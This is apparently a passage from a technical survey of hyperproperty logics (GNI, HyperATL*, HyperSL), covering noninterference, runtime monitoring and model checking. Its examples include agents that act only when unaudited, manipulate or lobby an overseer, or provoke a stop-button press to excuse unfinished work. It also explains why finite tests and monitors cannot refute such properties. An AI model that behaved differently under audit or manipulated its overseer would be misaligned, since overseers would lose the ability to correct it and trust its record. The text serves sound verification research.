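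A hyperproperty is subset-closed if, whenever a set of runs satisfies it, so do all its subsets. Clarkson and Schneider show that removing runs is safe for exactly these hyperproperties. Every hypersafety property is subset-closed. GNI is not, because removing π″ while keeping π and π′ can violate it, so GNI is not a hypersafety property.

Few ways of narrowing the two-step design preserve GNI. Suppose the agent must still accept all four secret sequences. For each sequence, the design could allow any of 15 non-empty sets of outputs, which gives 15⁴ = 50,625 combinations. (Some of these are impossible to implement, because the agent's first action would depend on the second audit.) GNI holds only if all four sets are the same, which is true of just 15 combinations.

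Those 15 suggest that we can remove nondeterminism safely by choosing which runs to drop based only on *l* and *o*. The match π″ has the same public record as π′, so a rule of this kind that keeps π′ also keeps π″. For example, an agent that always stays idle after two consecutive actions, whatever the audits, is a safe refinement of one that may do anything. Other refinements must be checked for GNI again.

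A designer who can do without public nondeterminism can instead prove observational determinism. On an input-total system, this implies GNI because some run has the secrets of π and the requests of π′, and its output must equal that of π′. Removing runs doesn't break observational determinism, so GNI still holds as long as the final program accepts every input.

### The proof that GNI is hyperliveness

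GNI is hyperliveness if every finite set M of finite partial runs can be extended to a set that satisfies GNI. The set of all runs, meaning all infinite sequences of truth values for *h*, *l* and *o*, is such an extension for every M.

This set extends M because every finite partial run is the beginning of some infinite sequence. It also satisfies GNI. Given any π and π′, take the sequence that has the value of *h* from π and the values of *l* and *o* from π′ at each position. It is a sequence of truth values, so it belongs to the set and can serve as π″. ∎

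A much smaller extension also works. If M contains n partial runs, we can continue each in any way and then add the combined run for every pair. There are at most n secret sequences and n public records, so the result has at most n² runs, and it contains a match for every pair. Clarkson and Schneider use a similar closure argument to prove that all "possibilistic" information-flow policies are hyperliveness. These policies can be stated as requiring that certain further runs exist, given the ones that do.

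The proof that uses the set of all runs gives a quick general test for hyperliveness: a hyperproperty is hyperliveness if the set of all runs satisfies it. The audit-deletion formula and the formula that compares a lobbying agent with a run without lobbying both pass. A hyperproperty can fail the test and still be hyperliveness. For example, "On every run, the agent eventually acts" is hyperliveness because every partial run can continue with an action, but it fails the test because the set of all runs contains one on which the agent never acts.

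A "for all, exists" prefix alone does not make a formula hyperliveness. Consider

∀π. ∃π′. G(o_π ↔ o_π′) ∧ G ¬o_π′

For every run there must be a run that has the same actions and also has no actions, so the formula holds exactly when the agent never acts. One partial run with an action refutes it. Realistic specifications often combine requirements that finite tests can refute with requirements that they cannot. If one adds the stop-button condition G(b_π → X ¬o_π) to GNI, a tester can refute the combined specification by observing the agent act after a press, but she can never refute it by finding a pair of runs without a match.

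The body of a formula doesn't determine whether the formula is hypersafety either. Finkbeiner calls a HyperLTL formula "temporal safety" if its body, read as an LTL formula, is a safety property, and he warns that this differs from hypersafety. GNI is temporal safety because its body is a single "always", but it is also hyperliveness.

### What this means for testing and monitoring

Suppose a tester restarts the two-step agent a thousand times with an audit at both steps, and it stays idle each time, though it often acts without audits. These results look like strong evidence against GNI, but they don't refute it, because the agent might act under audit at the next restart.

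With an agent this small, she could still confirm GNI by seeing all 16 runs. If the runs have no limit on their length, she can't confirm it either. However many runs she has seen, the system may have another whose secrets and outputs both differ from those of every other run. GNI fails if no run combines that run's secrets with another run's outputs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) calls a hyperproperty monitorable if every finite observation has some finite extension that permanently settles whether it holds. For runs of unlimited length, no finite observation settles GNI in either direction, so it is not monitorable.

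The argument assumes that the tester knows nothing about the system beyond what she has observed. Even weak additional knowledge can change the result. If the two-step agent is deterministic and input-total, GNI is equivalent to observational determinism, and two runs with different outputs refute it. If every possible output has a probability of at least 5 per cent for each secret sequence, and the restarts are independent, the chance of missing a given possible output in 100 restarts is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A thousand idle runs would then be very strong evidence of a violation, though not proof. The 5 per cent minimum is unrealistic for long runs, because each particular sequence of outputs may be extremely rare.

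Runtime monitors, which check a system while it operates, face the same limit. Finkbeiner describes a basic algorithm for formulas that have only "for all" quantifiers and a safety body. It stores the runs seen so far and, for every tuple of them, tracks the state of an automaton that detects violations. For observational determinism, it reports an error as soon as some pair of runs violates the property. To report a violation of GNI, a monitor would have to establish that the third run that some pair requires will never appear.

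Chalupa and colleagues get around this by letting the monitor construct runs as well as observe them. Their formulas can include generators, functions that take observed runs and return a set of constructed ones. In GNI, π and π′ still range over observed runs, but π″ ranges over the output of a generator. The monitor can then search the constructed runs for a match instead of waiting to observe one.

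Some requirements can be monitored despite their quantifier alternation. Chalupa and colleagues also monitor linearizability, a "for all, exists" requirement on data structures that several processes use at once. For each observed history of operations, there must be an equivalent history in which the operations happen one after another. The second history need not be a run of the system, so the monitor can try all the finitely many reorderings of the first.

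For GNI, they tested 30 small C and C++ programs, some with known vulnerabilities. A fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many varied inputs, ran each program 200 times. One monitor searched only these runs for π″ and reported a violation for 27 programs. The other searched for a run with the required secrets and public record using symbolic execution, which explores the paths through a program's code with symbols in place of concrete inputs. It found matches for every observed pair in at least seven of those 27 programs, so the first monitor's alarms for those programs were false. The second monitor was also often faster because it didn't have to go through all the stored runs, but on one program it took 24.6 seconds, compared with 8.5 for the first.

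How far to trust such a verdict depends on the generator. If it returns only runs that the system can produce, each match it finds is genuine. "GNI holds" then means that every pair among the 200 observed runs has a match, though an unobserved pair may still lack one. A reported violation is conclusive only if the generator finds a match whenever one exists. A symbolic search that stops early may miss a match, so its failure to find one doesn't prove a violation.

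Constructed runs also help with requirements that a monitor could refute without them. In another experiment, a simulated robot crossed a 10-by-10 grid towards a secret target, while an observer saw only which area of the grid it was in. The robot's route could reveal the target, which violates observational determinism. A monitor that only watched often needed hundreds of runs to detect the violation, and when the public input listed more than nine areas, it detected none in 2,048 runs. When a generator sampled further runs with the same public input, the monitor typically needed one or two observed runs.

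The generator can also work from a model of the system. Chalupa and colleagues describe earlier work by Stucki and co-authors on distributed data minimization, a privacy requirement with two "for all" quantifiers followed by two "exists" quantifiers, which cannot be monitored from observations alone. Stucki and co-authors extract a tree of symbolic executions from the program in advance. Their monitor uses this tree to fill in the "exists" quantifiers, while the "for all" quantifiers range over observed runs.

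## Choosing what the matching run may depend on, with HyperATL*

GNI lets the matching run depend on everything in the two given runs, including secrets that have yet to arrive. Beutner and Finkbeiner show why this can be too permissive with an example in which a scheduler decides, at each step, which of two subprograms will handle the next secret input. Subprogram P1 leaks information if the secret is odd, and P2 leaks information if it is even.

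They leave open what a leak looks like. Suppose that the public output *o* is 0 if the subprogram's assumption was right and 1 if it was wrong. A scheduler that always picked the right subprogram would keep *o* at 0, and the output would carry no information. Here are three steps with the secrets odd, even, odd:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | odd | even | odd |
| Subprogram on the matching run | P2 | P1 | P2 |
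| Output on the matching run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subprogram under a real scheduler | P1 | P2 | P1 |
| Output under the real scheduler | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GNI holds for this system because, for any secrets and outputs, the matching run uses the right subprogram wherever the output should be 0 and the wrong one wherever it should be 1. To choose this way, a scheduler would have to know each secret before the subprogram starts, and a real one doesn't.

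The real scheduler in the table starts with P1 and after that uses whichever subprogram would have been right one step earlier. An observer who knows this rule can recover every secret. P1 ran first and the output was 1, so the first secret was odd. The scheduler therefore used P2 next, and the output was again 1, so the second secret was even. The same method works against any deterministic rule the observer knows, because each secret she recovers lets her work out the scheduler's next choice.

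The example depends on the two leaks looking alike. If P1 leaked by printing "odd" and P2 by printing "even", GNI would already fail, because no run prints "odd" at a step where its secret is even.

### Games and the strategy quantifier

To rule out foreknowledge, a formula has to state who makes which choice. The model for this is a concurrent game structure, which consists of

- a finite set of states, one of them initial, with a label that lists the propositions true in each state;
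- a finite set of players and a finite set of moves;
- a transition function, which takes the current state and one move from every player to the next state.

For systems with inputs and outputs, Beutner and Finkbeiner use three players. H picks the secret inputs, L picks the public inputs, and N makes all other choices. In the scheduler system, N is the scheduler and L has no choices to make. For the agent in the earlier examples, H decides when to audit, L sends the requests, and N chooses the outcomes of the agent's coin tosses.

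By default, all players move at once, so no player sees another's current move. The model can also divide a step into stages, so that players in later stages see the moves made in earlier ones. If N were placed in a stage after H, the scheduler would see each secret before picking a subprogram.

HyperATL* has one kind of quantifier, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π, where A is a group of players:

φ ::= ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. φ | a_π | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

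The quantifier comes from an older logic, ATL*, which cannot compare runs. As in HyperCTL*, quantifiers may appear anywhere in a formula. A strategy for a player maps each finite history of states to a move, and in a game with stages it also takes the moves already made in the current step. Let F_A contain one strategy for each player in A, and let out(s, F_A) be the set of all runs from state s on which the players in A follow these strategies while everyone else moves freely. Then:

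- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. φ is true if there is some F_A such that, for every run p in out(s, F_A), φ is true once π stands for p.

The state s is the current state of the most recently chosen run, or the initial state if no run has been chosen yet. The remaining clauses are the same as in HyperCTL*.

The definition contains an "exists" over strategies and a "for all" over the resulting runs. If A is empty, there are no strategies to choose and out(s, F_A) contains every run from s, so the quantifier means "for all runs". If A contains all the players, their strategies fix every move, so exactly one run results. The players can agree in advance on the moves that produce any given run of the system, so the quantifier means "there exists a run". HyperATL* therefore includes HyperCTL* and HyperLTL, and ∀π and ∃π remain as abbreviations for these two cases.

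### Which runs come first

In a formula ∀π. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π′. φ, the semantics fixes π as an infinite run before a strategy for π′ is chosen. The strategy can therefore depend on all of π, including its future, but only on the part of π′ that has happened so far, since the players outside A are still free to move.

Square brackets around the quantifiers change this. In [∀π. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π′] φ, two copies of the system run side by side, and a strategy maps their joint history to a move. The players in A can therefore base each move on the past of both runs, but not on the future of either.

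The difference shows in a requirement that looks trivial. On an input-total system, the formula

∀π. ∃π′. G(h_π ↔ h_π′)

is true because π matches itself. The bracketed version, [∀π. ∃π′] G(h_π ↔ h_π′), is false. The second copy has to settle each secret in the same step as the first copy, and it can guess wrong. One can repair this by putting a dummy state in front of the second copy, so that it runs one step late, and comparing h_π with X h_π′. The second copy can then see each secret before it has to copy it.

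With ∃π′ inside the brackets, the formula requires a step-by-step strategy for building the matching run. As explained earlier, the unbracketed formula is true whenever such a strategy exists, but it can also be true without one. The same holds with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π′ in place of ∃π′.

Strategies do not carry over from one quantifier to the next. In ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. ∀π′. φ, the run π′ ranges over all runs of the system, including those on which the players in A do not follow the strategy they used for π. HyperATL* therefore cannot directly express that an agent has a policy whose runs, compared with each other, satisfy some hyperproperty. Beutner and Finkbeiner left this out deliberately, because it would make model checking undecidable. A later extension, HyperATL*_S, lets a formula require several players to share a strategy. *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (Beutner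 and Finkbeiner, 2023) proves that model checking stays decidable for this extension.

### Strategic noninterference

Beutner and Finkbeiner's stricter version of GNI, strategic noninterference or stratNI, is

∀π. ⟨⟨N, L⟩⟩π′. G( (l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′) )

For every run, N and L must be able to reproduce its public record whatever secrets H picks along the way. L only has to copy the public inputs, but N has to produce the right outputs without relying on secrets H has not yet picked.

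On input-total systems, stratNI implies GNI. Let π and π′ be any two runs. By stratNI, N and L have strategies that reproduce the public record of π′ against every behaviour of H. Let H play the secrets of π one after another, which an input-total system allows. The resulting run has the secrets of π and the public record of π′, as GNI requires. ∎

The scheduler system shows that the converse fails. To reproduce a run on which *o* is always 0, N must pick the right subprogram at every step, but whichever one its strategy picks first, H can choose the secret that makes that pick wrong. No strategy for N works, so stratNI fails although GNI holds. If N moves in a later stage than H, stratNI holds too. The order of moves is therefore part of the specification and should match the real system.

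A formula can also put conditions on the scheduler. If *c* means that P1 has just run, adding G F c_π′ ∧ G F ¬c_π′ to the body requires a strategy that runs both subprograms infinitely often.

StratNI requires only that N *can* produce every public record under any secrets, so N may still act in a way that reveals them. Like GNI, StratNI can therefore stop holding when a later design step removes nondeterminism.

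Conversely, stratNI can fail although a safe scheduler exists. Suppose N chooses at each step between printing 0 and printing the secret bit. Runs that print 1 are impossible when all secrets are 0, so GNI and stratNI both fail. But a scheduler that always prints 0 leaks nothing. If a system has no public inputs, changing one quantifier is enough to ask whether such a scheduler exists:

∃π. ⟨⟨N⟩⟩π′. G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

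This requires a single output sequence that N can maintain against all secrets. The printing system satisfies this requirement, but the original scheduler system does not. The formula no longer works with public inputs, because π fixes one input sequence and the scheduler's rule has to work for all of them.

### A sender who can see the hidden state

GNI treats the secret inputs as a sequence fixed in advance. But people and programs often choose their inputs in response to what they see, which can open a channel that GNI does not detect. The standard example comes from Wittbold and Johnson's *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems* (1990). In each round, the system picks a hidden bit *b* and shows it to the sender of the secrets. It then reads a secret bit *h* and publishes *o* = *h* XOR *b*, which is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. This is a one-time pad, an encryption method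 that masks each bit of a message with a fresh random bit.

O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, write the system as a short program and spell out how the sender can misuse it. To transmit a message bit *z*, she enters *h* = *z* XOR *b*. The system then publishes (*z* XOR *b*) XOR *b*, which equals *z*. The message 1, 0, 1 might go through like this:

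| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message bit *z* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden bit *b*, shown to the sender | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Secret input *h* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Public output *o* | 1 | 0 | 1 |

GNI holds because, for any secrets *h* and any outputs *o*, the hidden bits *b* = *h* XOR *o* produce that combination. Someone who sees the outputs 1, 0, 1 cannot rule out any sequence of secret inputs, but she has still received the message. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the message is never an input to the program or one of its initial values. They conclude that a security condition should protect the sender's rule for picking inputs, not just the inputs.

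The sender can also leak a secret unknowingly. Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, retell an example by David Sands in which a customer, Alice, enters her credit card number on a website. The site gives her a discount code to enter later. The code is her encrypted card number, and when she enters it, the site decrypts it and sends the number to Bob. In the one-bit version, the card number is *x*, the site picks a hidden *k* and shows Alice *k* XOR *x*, and Bob receives *k* XOR *y*, where *y* is whatever Alice enters later. Both values Bob can receive are compatible with all four combinations of *x* and *y*. But if Alice enters the code as expected, Bob receives *x*.

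Wittbold and Johnson's remedy is nondeducibility on strategies (NDS). Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014), in *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, define it as the requirement that a public observer could see exactly the same things under any two strategies of the sender. Equivalently, every possible public record must remain possible whatever strategy the sender uses. In HyperATL*, this becomes

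¬∃π. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩π′. ( G(l_π ↔ l_π′) → F ¬(o_π ↔ o_π′) )

For every run, H must be unable to force different outputs when the public inputs are the same. The one-time pad with a visible bit fails this requirement. If a run always publishes 0, H can make the system publish 1 every time by always entering the opposite of *b*.

*A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* shows that NDS implies GNI on input-total systems. If GNI fails, some sequence of secrets is incompatible with some public record. H can then avoid the outputs of that record by playing the sequence regardless of what it observes. This is a strategy, so NDS fails too. The converse does not hold, because the visible one-time pad satisfies GNI but not NDS.

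StratNI in turn implies NDS. If N and L can reproduce a public record against everything H does, H cannot also have a strategy that avoids it. The converse fails for the scheduler system, which violates stratNI but satisfies NDS, because for any strategy H might use, some sequence of scheduling choices produces the desired outputs. Neither side can guarantee success, as in a game where two people simultaneously show a coin and one of them wins if the coins match. When only one player moves at a time, one side always has a winning strategy, so NDS and stratNI are equivalent.

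### What the sender actually sees

The NDS formula gives H more information than many real senders have. Strategies in HyperATL* depend on the full state, so once the hidden bit is part of the state, H can use it, even if no one in the real system can observe it.

Clark and Hunt compare two versions of the one-time pad that differ only in when the sender sees the bit:

- If the system shows *b* before it reads *h*, the sender can transmit any message.
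- If it shows *b* only after it has read *h*, she cannot use it, since the next round has a fresh bit.

They classify the second version as secure. The HyperATL* formula rejects it if the model picks *b* before *h*, because H then sees *b* in the state. StratNI also rejects it, because N has to choose *b* before it knows *h*.

This system is easy to fix. Nobody sees or uses *b* before *h* arrives, so the model can let N pick *b* after *h*. The set of possible inputs and outputs stays the same, and N can always choose *b* = *h* XOR *o*, so the system satisfies both NDS and stratNI. The same fix works whenever the model can postpone a hidden choice until after the secret without changing what anyone sees.

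In general, the sender may see only part of the state. Cassez and colleagues handle this in their definition of NDS, where the sender's strategy depends only on her own actions and observations. A logic can do the same by attaching an observation to each strategy and requiring the same move after any two histories that look alike under it. Because this requirement compares runs, *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) can translate between two stronger logics, one in which strategies depend on partial observations and one in which they can depend on the whole state but formulas can compare the runs they produce. Formulas translate in both directions as long as they don't place strategy quantifiers under temporal operators. Model checking is undecidable for both logics, so allowing partial observation in general makes model checking harder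 than assuming that every player sees the whole state.

Much of this is unnecessary for deterministic systems. Clark and Hunt prove that a deterministic program that is secure against every fixed stream of inputs is also secure against every strategy. A sender who knows such a program can predict all its outputs, so she gains nothing by reacting to them. If a deterministic system is also input-total, N has no real choices, so NDS and stratNI, like GNI, are equivalent to observational determinism.

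### Matching in lock-step

Simulation-based security replaces the search for a whole matching run with a relation between states. Beutner and Finkbeiner define a security simulation as a relation R such that, whenever (s, t) is in R,

- s and t have the same output;
- for every step from s to a state s′ and every possible secret h′, there is a step from t to some t′ with the secret h′ and the same public input, and (s′, t′) is again in R.

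A system is simulation secure if some security simulation relates the initial state to itself. Whatever one run does next, the other run can take a step that looks the same, even with a different secret. Repeating this step matches any public record under any strategy of H. On input-total systems, simulation security therefore implies NDS, and hence GNI.

With brackets and a one-step delay, HyperATL* can express this:

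[∀π. ⟨⟨N⟩⟩π′] ( G(l_π ↔ X l_π′) → G(o_π ↔ X o_π′) )

Here π′ comes from a copy of the system with one dummy state added at the start, so N sees each step of π before having to match that step. For the formula to agree with the definition, N must also move after H and L within each step, because in the definition t′ is chosen with the new secret h′ already known.

This detail affects how simulation security compares with stratNI. The scheduler system is simulation secure because, from any state, either secret can occur with either output, so the relation "has the same output" satisfies the definition. But stratNI fails if the scheduler has to move without seeing the secret. If N moves after H, simulation security implies stratNI, because N can build its strategy by following the relation.

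Matching in lock-step can reject systems that no observer could exploit. Cassez and colleagues describe a machine that publishes 0 at the first two positions and then repeats one bit forever. If the first secret is 1, the machine picks this bit at once, without showing it. If the first secret is 0, it picks the bit one step later. Both bits are possible under every strategy of the sender, so the machine satisfies NDS. It also satisfies stratNI, because N knows from the start which bit the given run repeats. But no security simulation exists, because it would have to relate the undecided state after secret 0, which has two possible futures, to one of the decided states after secret 1, which has only one.

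One reason to accept such false alarms is that systems are rarely used alone. Cassez and colleagues note that two components can each satisfy a condition such as GNI or NDS while their combination does not. McCullough introduced restrictiveness in response to this problem, and Cassez and colleagues base a condition closely related to simulation security on it. A relation between states is also a convenient proof, because one can check it step by step without reasoning about infinite runs.

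Beutner and Finkbeiner ran their prototype tool, hyperatlmc, on four programs, and the results distinguished several of these conditions. One program satisfied every condition they tested. Another had outputs that varied with the public inputs, and a third was nondeterministic but still simulation secure. The fourth failed simulation security but passed an approximation of GNI in which the matching run can look three steps ahead. No check took longer than 123 milliseconds, though the programs were chosen to be very simple.

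### Choosing between the conditions

The table assumes input-total systems.

| Condition | Who chooses | What the chooser sees | What it implies | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNI | Whoever builds the matching run | Both given runs in full, including future secrets | None of the others | The secrets don't depend on anything the system shows the sender |
| NDS | H picks a strategy, then the other players try to produce the given public record | H sees the state so far, or only her own observations in the version by Cassez and colleagues; the other players know H's strategy | GNI | The sender may react to what she sees, deliberately or not |
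| StratNI | N, while L copies the public inputs | The given public record in full, but secrets only as they arrive | NDS and GNI | A real component, such as a scheduler, makes the choices and cannot know future secrets |
| Simulation security | N, one step at a time | Both runs up to now, the given run's next step and the new secret | NDS and GNI, and also stratNI if N moves after H | The system will be part of a larger one, or a step-by-step proof is needed |

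## Choosing what the environment does in the alternative run

If an agent had behaved differently, its overseer might have pressed the stop button at another time or not at all. Whether a requirement about the alternative run holds can therefore depend on what the overseer does in that run. In the lobbying car factory example, the model determined how the environment behaved. The formula can also specify this behavior, and different specifications can give opposite results.

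A small model shows this. At each step, an agent sets a light to red or green while an overseer simultaneously decides whether to press a stop button. Let *r* mean that the light is red, *b* that the overseer has pressed the button at this position or earlier, and *o* that the agent is working. At position 0, the light is green, the overseer has not pressed the button, and the agent is working. At each later position, the agent works if and only if *b* was false at the previous position.

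The overseer in this example presses exactly when she sees a red light, so a red light at position 1 makes *b* true from position 2. The model omits her rule and allows a press at any step.

### "Exists" also picks the presses

The sentence "the agent could have shown a red light and kept working" seems to translate into

∃π′. X r_π′ ∧ G o_π′

This formula is true because the model has a run on which the light is red and nobody presses, but no such run can happen with the actual overseer. An "exists" quantifier ranges over complete runs, including the inputs, and any run that makes the formula true is enough. In HyperATL*, ∃π′ stands for a joint strategy of all players, so the overseer helps satisfy the specification.

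The same problem can make the lobbying requirement useless. It requires that for every actual run, there is a run without lobbying on which the press comes at the same time. If the model treats the press as a free input, every agent that lobbies meets this requirement, because there is always a run on which the agent refrains from lobbying and people press when they did before.

GNI avoids the problem because its body requires all the third run's inputs to match inputs in the two given runs, so the existential quantifier ranges only over the system's own choices.

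If the overseer's rule is known, the easiest remedy is to build it into the model. Her presses then follow the rule in every run, and the formula about the red light becomes false, as it should. If the rule is unknown, or the requirement should hold for many overseers, the formula has to specify what she does.

### The same presses or the same overseer

Suppose the agent shows a red light at position 1 only. The overseer presses the button, and the agent stops. Would it have kept working if the light had stayed green?

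| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual run:** light | green | red | green | green |
| *b* | no | no | yes | yes |
| agent | works | works | works | stopped |
| **Green light, same presses:** *b* | no | no | yes | yes |
| agent | works | works | works | stopped |
| **Green light, same overseer:** *b* | no | no | no | no |
| agent | works | works | works | works |

If the alternative run replays the presses, the agent stops anyway. The corresponding requirement is

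∀π. ∀π′. (G ¬r_π′ ∧ G(b_π ↔ b_π′)) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

It is true in the model, because only the presses determine when the agent works. If the alternative run keeps the overseer's rule instead, nobody presses and the agent keeps working, so the agent's behavior depends on the light.

Replaying the inputs shows how the agent responds to a given signal, whatever caused it. This is the right test for the monitoring flag and for obedience to a stop button. It also suits environments that don't react to the agent, such as a calendar of audits fixed in advance. But it cannot detect the agent's influence on the overseer, because it assumes that her presses would have been the same. In the example, it even requires her to press at a green light, which she never does.

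Keeping the overseer's strategy answers "What difference did the agent's choice make, including its effect on the overseer?" Requirements against manipulation need this version.

Confusing the two can let an agent excuse its own failures. Beutner and Finkbeiner express a requirement known as good-enough synthesis, under which a strategy has to succeed only on input sequences for which success is possible. With *t* for "the agent has finished its job", it becomes

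⟨⟨agent⟩⟩π. ∀π′. (G(b_π ↔ b_π′) ∧ F t_π′) → F t_π

Suppose the job takes ten steps of work. An agent that shows a red light at position 1 gets itself stopped and never finishes. It still satisfies the formula as long as it works whenever it can, because no run with the same early press finishes the job either. Yet the agent would have finished if it had shown the same overseer a green light.

The difference between the two readings depends on what the overseer can see. If she follows a fixed rule, her presses on the two runs can differ only after she has seen a difference between them. If she cannot see the light, she presses at the same times on both runs, and the two readings coincide. If she sometimes decides by tossing a coin, the model needs a separate player for the coin, and the formula must specify whether the tosses are the same on both runs.

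### An overseer who may do anything

A requirement can also be about the worst case. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩π′. φ is true if the agent has a strategy that guarantees φ whatever the overseer does. In the example, the agent cannot guarantee that it keeps working, since she may press at any time. This reading suits guarantees of robustness, but it is too strict for judging what an agent could have done in its actual situation, because the agent may have had a good alternative given how its overseer would actually have behaved.

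The order can also be reversed, so that the overseer first commits to a strategy and the agent then responds. HyperATL* writes this ⟦overseer⟧π′. φ, which means that for every strategy of the overseer, some run on which she follows it satisfies φ. Nondeducibility on strategies has this form. Here it matters how much she can see. Let φ mean that her reaction doesn't fit the light:

X(r_π′ ↔ ¬X b_π′)

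The formula φ is true when there is a mismatch, meaning that the light is red at position 1 and nobody has pressed by position 2, or the light is green and somebody has. An overseer who sees the light can always avoid a mismatch by following the red-light rule, so ⟦overseer⟧π′. φ is false. If the overseer can't see the light, an agent that knows her strategy can show the colour that produces a mismatch, so the corresponding statement is true. HyperATL* cannot express this second statement because its strategies always depend on the full state.

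Limiting what the overseer sees makes no such difference in ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩π′. φ. Once the agent's strategy is fixed, even an overseer who sees nothing can produce any sequence of presses by counting steps.

### Players who share a strategy

HyperATL*_S, the extension that Beutner and Finkbeiner developed for strategy sharing, adds a constraint to each quantifier:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩_ξ π. φ

Here ξ is a set of pairs of players, and the two players in each pair must use the same strategy. Both must belong to A, or both must be outside it. With *t* for "the robots have reached the target" and ξ for all pairs of robots in a team A, Beutner and Finkbeiner write

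⟨⟨A⟩⟩_ξ π. ⟦A⟧π′. (¬t_π′) U t_π

The formula means that the robots can reach the target with one common strategy, and that no separate strategies would guarantee an earlier arrival. An engineer could then install the same program on every robot without delaying their guaranteed arrival.

A player can also belong to the team on one run and to the environment on the other. In another of the paper's examples, a scheduler grants work to two workers. Work begins after one step if both workers request it and after two steps if only one does. The scheduler and both workers can therefore start work sooner on the first run than the scheduler and one worker can guarantee on the second, where the other worker is part of the environment and might not cooperate.

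The constraint ties different players together on one run. It does not tie the overseer on π to the overseer on π′, because each quantifier picks new strategies. Putting two copies of the red-light system into one game and making their two overseers share a strategy would give the "same presses" reading again. All players in this logic see the full state of the game, so two overseers with the same strategy would make the same move at every step and press at the same times.

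This property also makes sharing easy to check, because the model-checking algorithm only has to keep the moves of sharing players equal at each step instead of comparing whole strategies.

### Naming strategies with HyperSL

To carry an overseer's strategy from one run to another, a formula needs a name for it. Ordinary strategy logic has such names, but it evaluates temporal formulas on one run at a time. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), in *Hyper Strategy Logic*, combined named strategies with named runs. The grammar of their logic, HyperSL, is

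φ ::= ∀x. φ | ∃x. φ | ψ[π₁ : x⃗₁, …, πₘ : x⃗ₘ]

ψ ::= a_π | φ_π | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

A variable x stands for a strategy, and each x⃗ lists one strategy for each player. Together these strategies determine every move, so they produce exactly one run, and the matching π stands for that run. The formula φ_π is true if φ holds in the current state of π.

With the agent's strategy first and the overseer's second, the requirement "if the light had stayed green, the agent would have worked at the same times" becomes

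∀x. ∀y. ∀z. (G ¬r_π′ → G(o_π ↔ o_π′)) [π : (x, y), π′ : (z, y)]

The variable y occurs in both lists, so both runs have the same overseer. The formula is false. For a counterexample, let y be the red-light rule, let x show red at position 1, and let z always show green.

The readings of the environment now differ only in how the overseer's strategy for π′ is chosen in the formula. The last column shows the result of each reading for the actual run from the earlier table, with x and y as in the counterexample.

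| Quantifiers for π′ | Strategies on π′ | What the overseer does | Could the agent have kept working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∃z. ∃w. | (z, w) | Whatever helps | Yes |
| ∃z. ∃w., plus G(b_π ↔ b_π′) in the body | (z, w) | Presses when she actually did | No |
| ∃z. ∀w. | (z, w) | Anything, and the agent must be prepared for it | No |
| ∀w. ∃z. | (z, w) | Follows any rule, which the agent may know | No |
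| ∃z. | (z, y) | Follows her actual rule | Yes, with a green light |

The two "yes" answers have different reasons. In the first row, the overseer might not press, even at a red light. In the last row, the agent has to keep the light green.

Nash equilibrium, in game theory, already relies on the last reading, since it requires that no player would do better by changing strategy while all the others keep theirs. Ordinary strategy logic can express this if each player either reaches a goal or doesn't. Beutner and Finkbeiner use HyperSL for players who also care how soon they reach their goal, which requires comparing the runs with and without the deviation.

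### What can be checked

Model checking for full HyperSL is undecidable, so no algorithm can check every formula on every finite model. Beutner and Finkbeiner identify a decidable fragment, HyperSL[SPE] ("single path elimination"). In this fragment, a formula's quantifiers must split into consecutive blocks, one for each run, and each run's strategies must come from its own block. The fragment covers every property that HyperATL*_S can express with all quantifiers at the front.

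The algorithm eliminates the runs one at a time, starting with the last, and picks moves step by step instead of whole strategies. Once it has eliminated a run, it can discard the strategies that produced it. The blocks matter because a strategy that occurs on two runs would have to give the same move after the same history on both, and the algorithm keeps no record of that move. The first four rows of the table fit into the fragment, but the last row and the formula for Nash equilibria do not.

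Beutner and Finkbeiner describe the fragment as the largest that one can define by the quantifier prefix alone. That needs a qualification, because a shared overseer strategy is harmless if it stands under "for all". In the red-light model, two runs can come from the same overseer strategy exactly if they satisfy

C = (X(b_π ↔ b_π′)) W ¬(r_π ↔ r_π′)

Until the light differs, the next press must be the same. After that, her strategy can react differently on the two runs. The HyperSL formula with three "for all" quantifiers is therefore equivalent to a HyperLTL formula:

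∀π. ∀π′. C → (G ¬r_π′ → G(o_π ↔ o_π′))

The last row of the table can also be rewritten as the HyperATL* formula ∀π. ⟦overseer⟧π′. (C → ψ). If an overseer strategy fits the actual run, all its runs satisfy C, so one of them must satisfy ψ. If it does not fit, some run under it violates C, which makes the implication true. Both rewritten formulas are decidable, so a requirement that should hold for every overseer can still be checked automatically when her strategy is kept the same.

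Such a requirement may still be too strict. "Every overseer" includes one who presses the button whenever the agent shows a colour she dislikes, so the agent fails if anything she can see depends on its choice. Limiting what the overseer can see relaxes the requirement, and C can express this limit if the part after W becomes "the overseer has seen a difference". If she sees only her own button, that part never becomes true, and C reduces to G(b_π ↔ b_π′).

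The tool HyMASMC implements the algorithms for HyperATL*_S and HyperSL[SPE]. Beutner and Finkbeiner first compared it with MCMAS-SL[1G], an older checker for strategy logic, on a scheduling problem that involves only one run:

| States in the model | Reachable states | MCMAS-SL[1G] | HyMASMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 9 | 0.1 s | 0.4 s |
| 432 | 21 | 6.7 s | 1.9 s |
| 2,592 | 49 | 313.7 s | 24.5 s |
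| 15,552 | 113 | over 1 hour | 332.1 s |

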